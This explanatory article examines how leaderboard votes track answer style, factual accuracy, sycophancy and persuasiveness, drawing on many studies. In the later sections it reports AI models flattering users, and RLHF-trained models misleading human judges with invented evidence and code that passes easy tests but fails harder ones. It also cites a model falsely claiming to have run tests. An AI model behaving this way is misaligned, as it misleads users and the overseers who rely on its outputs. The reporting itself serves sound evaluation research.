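One reason may be that style control also removes some of the credit for quality. In the ibuprofen example, one model's answers might be longer because they include the warnings about blood-pressure drugs and kidneys, and another's because they repeat themselves. If both models write one standard deviation more than their opponents, LMSYS's length coefficient lowers each model's score by about 43 points. A model that leaves out the warnings gains by comparison. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, noting that working through the steps of a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and better.

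Scale AI's leaderboard, a clearer case, also adjusts for loading time because users tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI suspects that they take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models are slow because they reason at length before answering, and in Scale AI's data the reasoning versions of Anthropic's Claude models beat the ordinary ones on harder questions. Adjusting for loading time alone dropped the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. The adjustment treats the wait as a distraction, even though the model was using that time to work out its answer.

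Formatting can also have real value. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they were learning. The studies tested teaching materials rather than choices between two answers, but layout that helps students probably sometimes helps people reading a chatbot's answer too. On Compar:IA, code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on programming questions and 6% lower odds on writing tasks. The task labels were rough, but this pattern is consistent with voters rewarding formatting that suits the task.

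A single coefficient for all questions cannot reflect these differences. It lowers the score too much for a model that uses code blocks where they help and too little for one that uses them everywhere. Developers could also exploit it. In the same rough breakdown, bold text raised the odds by 39% on requests for advice and had no detectable effect on translations, so a model that used bold text only for advice could gain more votes than an average adjustment would take away.

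Features that the adjustment leaves out are even easier to exploit. Varied vocabulary had a stronger link with votes on Compar:IA than bold text did, but it is not among the four features that LMSYS adjusted for. Adjusting for length would not correct for it either, since the two are almost unrelated. Varied vocabulary may partly reflect a more specific answer, and rewarding that is reasonable. But a lab that trained its model to sound more varied, or just friendlier, would keep any votes it won that way. Adjusting for more features would close some of these gaps, but it would also remove more of the credit for any real quality that goes with those features.

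An experiment could separate the effect of markup from that of content by showing different voters the same answer with and without its headers and bold text. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running such randomised trials. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one. Length would be harder to test this way, because cutting half the words from an answer usually removes some of its content.

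Arena has never accepted that a vote for style is a mistake. In the 2024 study, LMSYS wrote that, for human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Arena also counts tone, formatting and emotional resonance, alongside helpfulness, as components of preference. On this view, a model that explains itself clearly and pleasantly deserves its votes, and style control is meant to show how much of its score comes from style. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a related point about AI judges in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*: removing a feature that people value can move a judge further from human preference.

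The argument is sound for a leaderboard of what people like. It fits less well with Arena's default ranking, which adjusts for length and layout and so no longer reflects the answers as people saw them. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and Arena publishes both for its text leaderboard. Someone choosing a chatbot to talk to every day has good reason to look at the raw ranking, because the style of the answers will matter to them as well as the substance. For a company whose models mostly pass their output to other software, headers and bold text have little value, as Liu points out, and the adjusted ranking is the better place to start.

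## How closely votes follow factual accuracy

Style control adjusts for how an answer looks, but not for whether it is true. Arena began checking factual accuracy in 2026. Its post *Factuality in the Arena*, published on 14 July, describes an audit of more than two million claims that models made in real battles. It also introduces a ranking that combines the audit results with the votes. This ranking covers the text and search leaderboards, and at launch users had to switch it on.

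### From answers to checked claims

Arena starts with a random sample of battles, breaks each answer into individual claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. For example, it would keep the claim that the US president is 82 years old, whether or not it is true, but not the claim that the president is doing a good job or a detail in an invented story. A system of AI search agents then looks up each remaining claim and estimates the probability that it is true. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a true claim as one that agrees with verifiable information from credible sources on the internet.

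Arena also calibrates the estimates, adjusting them so that, for example, about 80% of the claims rated 80% likely to be true are true. It does this by comparing the agents' raw estimates with claims it has already established as true or false. If only 80% of the claims rated 95% turned out to be true, a raw 95% would become 80%. This corrects overconfidence on average but does not show which individual claims the agents got wrong.

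The audit covered about 130,000 text battles, with more than 1.3 million claims, and about 40,000 search battles, with more than 700,000 claims. Text answers averaged five claims and search answers nearly ten. At least one of the two answers made a checkable claim in 76% of text battles and 88% of search battles. Arena rated 87% of the claims true in text and 89% in search. Arena sends questions to search models when they seem to need the web, which probably raises the text figure.

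Those rates are for single claims, and an answer usually makes several. If errors were independent, about 50% of answers with five claims (0.87⁵) and 31% of search answers with ten claims (0.89¹⁰) would contain no errors. The true shares are likely higher, because errors probably cluster in the same answers. Even so, voters must often choose between two answers that both contain a mistake.

### Which models rise and fall

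Arena fitted the ranking with factuality weights from 0% (votes only) to 100% (checked claims only). Models' scores at the two extremes had a weak positive correlation. Arena calls the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other. Most of the models that voters rank highest lose points as the factuality weight rises.

That last result follows almost automatically from the weak correlation, so it adds little new information and does not mean that voters prefer errors. If the correlation were 0.2, a model two standard deviations above average with voters would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average on factuality, so giving factuality more weight would usually lower the model's score. The same would happen with any other measure that is only weakly related to votes.

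The differences between developers are more informative. The table shows how their models stood in July 2026.

| Developer | Score as the factuality weight rises | Factuality over time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT) | Rises or stays flat | The only developer to improve steadily |
| xAI (Grok) | Rises or stays flat | Good in Grok 4, much worse in 4.1, better again from 4.20 to 4.5 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Falls or stays flat | Similar over the past year; Opus 4.5 was the most factual Opus model until 4.8 |
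| Google (Gemini) | Falls or stays flat | The Gemini 2.5 models are still the most factual |
| Meta (Muse Spark 1.1) | Falls heavily | Much better than the first Muse Spark, but still behind |
| Baidu (Ernie 5.1) | Falls heavily | |

Most open-weight models, which anyone can download, also lost points. Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hunyuan Hy3 were the exceptions. Across all models, claims about mathematics were the most reliable, and claims about law and government were the least reliable.

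This evidence does not cover the current leaders. IT之家 listed three Gemini 4 models and Meta's Muse Wonder in the top four places for the week of 16 to 22 November, and Arena added all four after the audit. Google's and Meta's models tended to lose points in July, but Meta's improved so much between two versions that the pattern may no longer hold.

Arena also found that vote-based scores had risen for nearly every developer, while only OpenAI's models had become steadily more factual. A developer can therefore win more votes for a year without making its models' claims more reliable. Some of those votes may reflect other real improvements, such as better code or instruction-following, which a factuality check doesn't measure. Newer models may also make more detailed claims, which are easier to get slightly wrong.

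Arena has not reported how often voters chose the answer with the more accurate claims, which would be the most direct measure. The correlation between models' scores cannot replace that measure, because a model can lose votes for its errors and still rank high because of its other merits.

### Combining votes and checked claims

To combine the two signals, Arena first turns each checked battle into a result that looks like a vote. If p(A) and p(B) are the average truth probabilities of the claims in the two answers, then

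A's factual result = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p(A) − p(B)) / T))

This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. A result of 0.5 is a tie, and a result near 1 is a clear win for A. Arena calls the result a soft outcome because it can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The temperature T sets how strongly a gap in accuracy affects the result. Arena chose T so that the factual results vary as much from battle to battle as human votes do. Because most votes are outright wins or losses, a typical gap in accuracy must also produce a fairly lopsided result.

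Take two invented answers to the ibuprofen question. Answer A makes five claims, about the dose, the kidneys, blood-pressure drugs and the history of ibuprofen. Their truth probabilities are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30, which average 0.80. Answer B makes three general claims that average 0.90. If T is 0.1, then

A's factual result = 1 / (1 + e^(0.10 / 0.1)) = 0.27

Arena then looks for the model strengths that best fit both the votes and the factual results. A loss measures how badly a set of strengths fits the data, and the computer minimises

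total loss = (1 − w) × vote loss + w × factuality loss

where w is the factuality weight. Both losses come from the Bradley–Terry model, and Arena adds a small penalty that discourages extreme scores.

With only two models, and each loss averaged over its battles, the best fit is a weighted average of the two win rates. Suppose that A's model wins 60% of the votes against B's and that its factual result is always 0.27. At the default weight of 25%, its combined win rate is

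0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.52

| Factuality weight | Combined win rate for A's model | Lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | +70 |
| 25% | 52% | +12 |
| 50% | 44% | −45 |
| 100% | 27% | −173 |

The two models swap ranks at a weight of about 30%. The arithmetic is more complicated on the real leaderboard, because each model's score depends on its results against many other models.

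If only one of the two answers in a battle makes checkable claims, Arena records a tie when those claims are true on the whole and a loss for that answer when they are false on the whole. If neither answer makes any, the battle counts only as a vote.

Under these rules, a model that never states a fact can't lose on factuality. If its opponents' claims are false on the whole in 5% of battles, it wins those and ties the rest, for an average factuality score of 0.525. Votes keep such a model off the top of the leaderboard. If it wins only 10% of them, its combined win rate is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.525, or about 21%.

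### Weak points of the audit

The 25% weight is a judgement. Arena says that it lowers inaccurate models' scores enough to keep them from ranking high while leaving room for the other things voters care about. In the invented example, though, A's model ranks first at a weight of 25% but not at 31%. Arena's post shows how scores change with the weight, but the leaderboard offers only the default. A larger weight would also tend to widen the margins of error, because Arena has checked far fewer battles than people have voted on.

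Averaging over claims ignores how much each error matters. If answer A's doubtful claim is the year ibuprofen went on sale, the mistake is harmless, and A is the better answer because it warns about kidneys and blood-pressure drugs. If the doubtful claim is that ibuprofen has no effect on those drugs, following A could hurt someone. Both versions average 0.80, so they get the same factual result. Answer B never mentions the drugs, but it loses no points for the omission because the audit scores only the claims an answer makes.

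The audit therefore favors cautious answers. Arena calls its own fact-checking "very pedantic" and says people would prefer a sparse answer that is 100% true to a helpful one that is 90% true only when the stakes are extremely high. That depends on which 10% is false, which the audit does not record. Votes make up three quarters of the combined score partly to counter the advantage for cautious answers, but they bring back the preferences that the audit was supposed to correct. A model could also raise its average by adding obvious truths. Five more claims at 0.99 would lift answer A from 0.80 to about 0.90, roughly level with B, without correcting anything.

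The audit leaves out many important errors because they cannot be checked against web pages. For example, a model might misread a contract that the user pasted in, or claim to have run tests when it did not. Arena classes the false claim about tests as a hallucination, a broader category that it considers harder to measure. A model can therefore score high on factuality and still make serious errors in the work that people most want done.

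The fact-checkers can also be wrong. Arena's help page gives the claim that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall as an example of incorrect information, but the tower has been that tall since 2022, when a new antenna added six metres. A search agent that relied on older pages could make the same mistake. Arena has not reported how often its agents misjudge claims or which models run them. The choice of model could matter, because Arena found in September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. Looking up a fact leaves less room for this bias than choosing between two answers, but the agents still have to decide which sources to believe.

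### How often voters pick the more accurate answer

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), an independent study, provides something close to the figure that Arena has not reported. It used 128,317 English-language Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. GLM 5.2, an AI model, scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. A 10 means every checkable claim is correct and any code would run. A 6 or 7 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong or made up, or fails to address a factual question.

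In battles where the two scores differed, the more accurate answer won 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win and leaving out "both are bad" votes. Fradkin and colleagues also sorted the scores into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). When the two answers fell into different groups, the higher one won 64% of the time. Both figures are far below 100%, but with tens of thousands of battles in each comparison, they are clearly above the 50% expected if votes were unrelated to accuracy.

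An accurate answer may win for other reasons, such as being longer or coming from a model that people like. Fradkin and colleagues therefore fitted a formula similar to style control's that includes accuracy, 13 presentation features and each model's general appeal. Voters punish large errors more reliably than small ones. The formula predicts that, with everything else equal, a user with average tastes will choose an answer that scores 10 for accuracy over one that scores 7 only 57% of the time, but will choose a 7 over a 3 in 73% of cases.

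Length can make up for a fair amount of inaccuracy. If everything else is equal, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time, a slightly larger advantage than an accuracy score of 10 has over a 7. The extra length adds 0.39 to the log-odds of winning, while scoring 6 instead of 10 subtracts 0.41. A long answer with a minor error is therefore almost evenly matched with a shorter one that has none. But judging by the spread of lengths in the data, one standard deviation means roughly three times as many words, and that much extra text may well contain something useful.

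#### A minority of attentive votes

The effect of accuracy varies widely among voters. In Fradkin and colleagues' main model, 16% of users give accuracy no weight. That figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. In a model that drops this assumption and fits the data equally well, 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers.

A version with three groups of users fits better. In this version, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it 5.3 times the average. The smallest group therefore accounts for about nine tenths of all the weight that users give to accuracy (0.17 × 5.3 ≈ 0.9). A rough calculation from the main estimates suggests that someone in that group would choose a response scoring 10 for accuracy over one scoring 7 about 82% of the time, while everyone else would choose it close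 to half the time.

This resembles the invented example in which the result depended on how many voters could check the facts. Fradkin and colleagues could not follow individual voters over time, so the 17% may be a particular kind of person, or ordinary people when they happen to know the subject. Accuracy counts for less on questions where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win, and the advantage of a 10 over a 7 shrinks there from 57% to 54%.

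#### How far to trust the scores

GLM 5.2 judged the answers from the text alone, and its scores are rough. Fradkin and colleagues had a second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore a sample, and the two models put 81% of the answers in the same group. They agreed on most high scores, but Claude gave a middle score to only 46% of the answers that GLM had scored in the middle. Random mistakes by the judge make votes look less sensitive to accuracy than they are.

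Other features of the scoring could have the opposite effect. For creative requests with nothing to check, GLM 5.2 scored whether the answer was consistent and followed the instructions, which voters can see for themselves. It may also favor some of the same qualities as voters, although it was instructed to ignore style and length. The 58% suggests that the link is real but modest.

The study also helps explain why Arena found such a weak correlation between votes and factuality. Only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores came from differences between models. The rest was between answers from the same model, though some of that came from the judge's inconsistency. When models' average accuracy is so similar, voters can respond to accuracy in individual battles without changing the ranking much.

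Surge AI's undated post on its review of 500 votes makes a much stronger claim, that Arena's users skim for two seconds and do not check facts. In one of its examples, a question about *The Wizard of Oz*, the winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a line when she first sees the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly said that she speaks it when she arrives in Oz. Such votes certainly happen, but voters who paid no attention to content would have trouble choosing a 7 over a 3 as reliably as Arena's do. Surge AI also does not say how many of its disagreements with voters were about facts rather than taste.

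#### Serving each user's taste

Fradkin and colleagues built their model to find out what a service could gain by matching answers to users. They simulated a service that knows each user's tastes and picks the best of ten models' answers for them. It would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single choice for everyone, 65% of the time. But pleasing people more would mean using models that are less capable on average, scoring 63 on a combined index of benchmarks compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 70.

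Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro about the user's tastes worked about as well, with a predicted win rate of 68%. Nearly all the gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, and changes in accuracy contributed little. No one voted on these tailored answers, so the reliability of the win rates depends on the formula used to predict them. Fradkin and colleagues point out that the formula gives credit for a link whether or not it works.

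### Citations that support nothing

Real votes suggest that people treat citations in a similar way. A citation links a claim to a web page as evidence, which makes the claim easy to check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

The researchers then examined 800 conversations more closely. An AI system split the answers into claims, fetched the page cited for each one and decided whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. In an otherwise even match, an answer that is one standard deviation ahead on either kind of citation should win about 57% of the time. Voters apparently gave about as much credit for an irrelevant page as for one that supported the claim.

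The result is better evidence of whether voters check sources than of whether they prefer false answers, because a claim can be true even if the page cited for it is irrelevant. Some of the irrelevant pages were on closely related subjects, and a reader would have had to study them to see the problem. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect in either direction, but 800 conversations may be too few to detect one. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, so answers with many citations may have won for other reasons.

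Another of their tests is more favourable to voters. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with a version that could search the web, in ordinary text battles with the citations hidden. Over 544 battles, users showed no clear preference, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without and the rest ties. But on questions that asked for a fact, they preferred the version with search by a margin too large to put down to chance. Since they couldn't see the citations, they may have recognised that its answers were more accurate, or they may just have liked the exact dates and figures.

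Human assessors can also prefer an answer that contains fewer of the relevant facts. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes two systems that a research team entered in TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology. In the first batch of questions, assessors rated one system 150 points higher, equivalent to winning 70% of comparisons, although it covered fewer of the facts on the organisers' list. In a second batch, the assessors first drew up their own lists of facts from the source documents, and the comparison across topics was inconclusive. Writing the lists may have changed what they paid attention to, but the topics were also different. The test measured how many facts an answer covered, not whether its claims were true.

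### What people ask for and what they choose

When asked directly what they want from AI, people most often ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI model should behave, taken from PRISM, a collection of surveys and conversations with participants in 75 countries. Truthfulness was at 49%, and the next most common request, for a helpful and friendly manner, was at 23%.

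They also checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Most conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 of the answers they examined made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a figure slightly off or a nonexistent book attributed to a real author. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most errors.

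Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the models in PRISM are at least two years old. The conversations do show how much a user's judgment of an answer depends on what they already know and believe. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning the model until it made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, received correct answers and dismissed them as propaganda.

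## Confidence, flattery and persuasion

When voters cannot check a claim, they still have to decide whether to believe it. An answer can persuade them by sounding certain, agreeing with what they already think, or arguing well for a wrong conclusion. Researchers cannot separate these effects from quality using Arena's votes alone, because confident answers are often also correct. They have therefore run experiments in which they control how the answers are written. In most of these, each person judged a single answer or chatbot, whereas an Arena voter compares two.

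### Sounding certain

In the standard experiment on confidence, from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), the researchers instructed language models to answer either with authority or in a cautious, uncertain way, without telling the crowd workers who judged the answers. One group of workers scored overall quality, and a different group marked errors. The 1,500 answers also included some written normally and some in simpler or more complex language. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

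Crowd workers overlooked factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than normal ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

The workers, who did not know about the instructions, saw two answers at a time, much as in a battle, but scored each one separately instead of choosing between them. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, which does not show which caused which, since a better answer may also sound more assured. The instructions also made cautious models refuse more often, 24% of requests compared with 3.5% normally, so Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals when comparing errors.

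One of their attention checks suggests why wording affects judgments of fact. They sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. The mismatch didn't make its facts any less true, but workers still marked it as less factual. The workers seem to have formed a general impression first and judged the details to match.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth while keeping the content of its answers the same. They asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, with help from a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. One question, taken from the Search Arena data, asked which investment firm had committed $5 billion to a fund for India in 2025. No firm had, but the chatbot answered BlackRock. About half the participants got a neutral chatbot. The rest got the same answers rewritten with emoji, emotional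 words and praise for the question. Everyone saw one chatbot's answer at a time and could search the web.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth added 0.72 to the log-odds that a participant would choose its answer. Someone who would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot half the time would accept it from the warm one 67% of the time. This effect is much larger than the tone coefficients in LMArena's regression, but those coefficients measure which of two answers people prefer, not whether they believe a given answer. The evidence is also fairly weak (p = 0.03). When the chatbot was right, warmth added 0.66, though that result fell just short of significance. Warmth probably makes people more willing to accept a chatbot's answers in general, which is harmful only when the answers are wrong.

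Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answer. Checking depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants visiting outside websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Warmth also did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers, partly because someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

### Agreeing with the user

Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts justify. Suppose someone writes that they have taken ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets for years, so it must be safe. A sycophantic answer would reassure them instead of explaining why the combination can still cause harm.

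*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

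The sycophantic replies also changed how people saw the conflict. In the live chats, participants rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. For the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment in which they told some participants that the reply came from a person, which made no significant difference to either effect. Participants in these experiments never compared two replies, so the ratings do not show whether people would still prefer the flattering reply if they saw both.

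*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a blind comparison. In the study, 500 people discussed a personal matter with three unlabelled chatbots in random order. One chatbot affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, but all three had the same instructions on tone and formatting. When participants were asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

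People who picked the sycophantic chatbot mostly did so because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment, 391 people each used one chatbot, and the sycophantic version was rated higher for emotional support but not for information. So people can enjoy agreement without mistaking it for better advice. An Arena vote can't record that distinction, although Arena asks which answer is better, not which chatbot people want to keep talking to.

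#### A limit to flattery

Two other experiments suggest that models gain little from extra flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with no extra instructions and with instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. All four versions scored 53% or 54% on a general exam. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the version with no extra instructions 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

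Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. They gave the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and the ordinary one 4.41. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful than any other. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. Participants never saw the factual errors from the first test, so they were not choosing falsehoods over facts. They may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both.

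*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people slightly disliked additional sycophancy. Its 1,500 participants made decisions about investments, forecasts and sharing money, among other things, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the user was inclined to do. The share was 77% for a version told to be more sycophantic. Participants judged one version at a time, without knowing which it was, and rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. The differences are tiny, but they go against the idea that more flattery always earns more approval.

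Ordinary sycophancy also did not push people further towards their first inclination, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that it would. Advice from the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Even a slanted adviser can mention facts that the user had not considered. The more sycophantic chatbot left choices about as far apart as they were with no advice.

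These results are compatible with those of Cheng and Ibrahim and their colleagues, who compared sycophantic chatbots with ones that stayed neutral or disagreed. People seem to rate a model lower when it agrees with them less than they are used to, but little or no higher when it agrees more. The subject probably matters too, because being told you are wrong about a quarrel hurts more than being told you are wrong about a forecast. If people vote this way on a leaderboard, a blunt model would lose votes to its rivals, but a model that flattered more than its rivals would gain little.

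### Agreement in Arena's votes

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked for the same preference in real blind comparisons. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used an AI model to grade the answers in 12,759 Chatbot Arena battles on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. The preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in 51.8%.

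When the answers differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time (28.4 / 48.2). Fradkin and colleagues found a figure of 58% for the more accurate answer. Neither effect is overwhelming, and because the figures come from different scales and samples, they do not show that agreement matters more than accuracy.

Agreement is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sorted the users' claims by whether they were valid. They made the same comparison in two other collections: HH-RLHF, in which Anthropic paid crowd workers to choose the more helpful answer, and Community Alignment, which has choices by people in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

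| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when they had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, which is where agreement does most harm. But this group may be small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list any group with more than 100 comparisons, and with only about 100 the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The figures are also unadjusted, so the more agreeable answers may have won partly because they were longer or came from better models.

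The results for factual claims are more reassuring, because voters' preference for agreement was stronger when the claim was valid than when it was contested. They may therefore have been rewarding correct answers that happened to agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that human votes teach models to flatter. Community Alignment supports this conclusion, since its raters showed almost no preference for agreement and slightly preferred answers that resisted invalid moral claims. The preference for agreement depends heavily on who votes and what the organisers ask them to judge.

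### The GPT-4o update

User feedback has nevertheless helped to produce a seriously sycophantic product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began to reverse the update on 28 April, after users complained of constant flattery. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the new version had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

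Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions of a product, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. The automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

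The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made these changes at once, it is impossible to tell from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Unlike Arena's votes, the feedback did not require anyone to choose between two answers to the same question. A thumbs-up rates one answer on its own, and an A/B test compares two groups of people. But the feedback had the same weakness, because users reported whether they liked an answer, not whether it served them well.

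### Training for approval and for persuasion

Developers commonly train a program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will approve, and then adjust the chatbot to earn high scores from it. If people approve some wrong answers because they sound convincing, the chatbot could learn to be convincing instead of correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported exactly that. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, and paid them more for correct judgments. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They saw one output at a time and didn't know whether the model had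 produced it before or after the training.

Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
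| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

The trained model gave invented or selective evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests people tried but failed harder ones.

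#### A failed replication

The first row of that table is weaker direct evidence against Arena's votes than it looks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. They estimate that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Training under these conditions could make a chatbot's answers more convincing but not more accurate.

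Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning, again using a reward model trained on human preferences. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages and again hid the text from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, even with the newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Most of the gain therefore came from using the full passages.

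The critics repeated only one of the three versions and did not rerun the human judging, so the results for programming could still stand. Wen and colleagues defended their set-up as realistic in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that many developers shorten long texts and that people with little time cannot check a long document either.

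The second point applies to Arena, whose voters often cannot check an answer. But the chatbot can usually see the document the user pasted in, whereas the model in the original experiment mostly could not see the document. With better information, training on a reward learned from people's preferences made the model more accurate, so the 2024 result is best read as a warning about what happens when neither the model nor the judge can tell what is true.

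Hosking and colleagues had earlier suggested that training on approval makes models more assertive. They found that Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality scores. They compared only a few models, which differed in many other ways, and called the evidence preliminary.

An AI judge can also reward agreement, so replacing human voters with one would not by itself remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge. They wrote marking schemes that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than it did under schemes that played down the same values.

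#### Persuasive models make more errors

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* later that year), measured changes of opinion instead of approval. In three experiments with 76,977 people, nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than the model's size or tailoring the argument to the person.

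The methods worked by getting models to supply a lot of information, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. A model that produces facts and figures quickly may persuade people by the number of them and also get more of them wrong, so this does not mean that people found false claims more convincing than true ones.

The study shows that training can make a model more persuasive and less accurate at the same time. It does not show that persuasive answers win battles, because participants talked with a single model instead of comparing two. Long, detailed answers also tend to do well on Arena, where a voter who takes specific details as a sign of knowledge would make the same mistake.

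### What a second answer changes

Seeing two answers together could protect Arena's voters from some of these effects. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, warns that people who see one text in isolation may fail to think of better alternatives and rate it too highly. If one answer in a battle calls ibuprofen safe and the other warns about taking it with blood-pressure tablets, the voter learns that the combination is worth checking.

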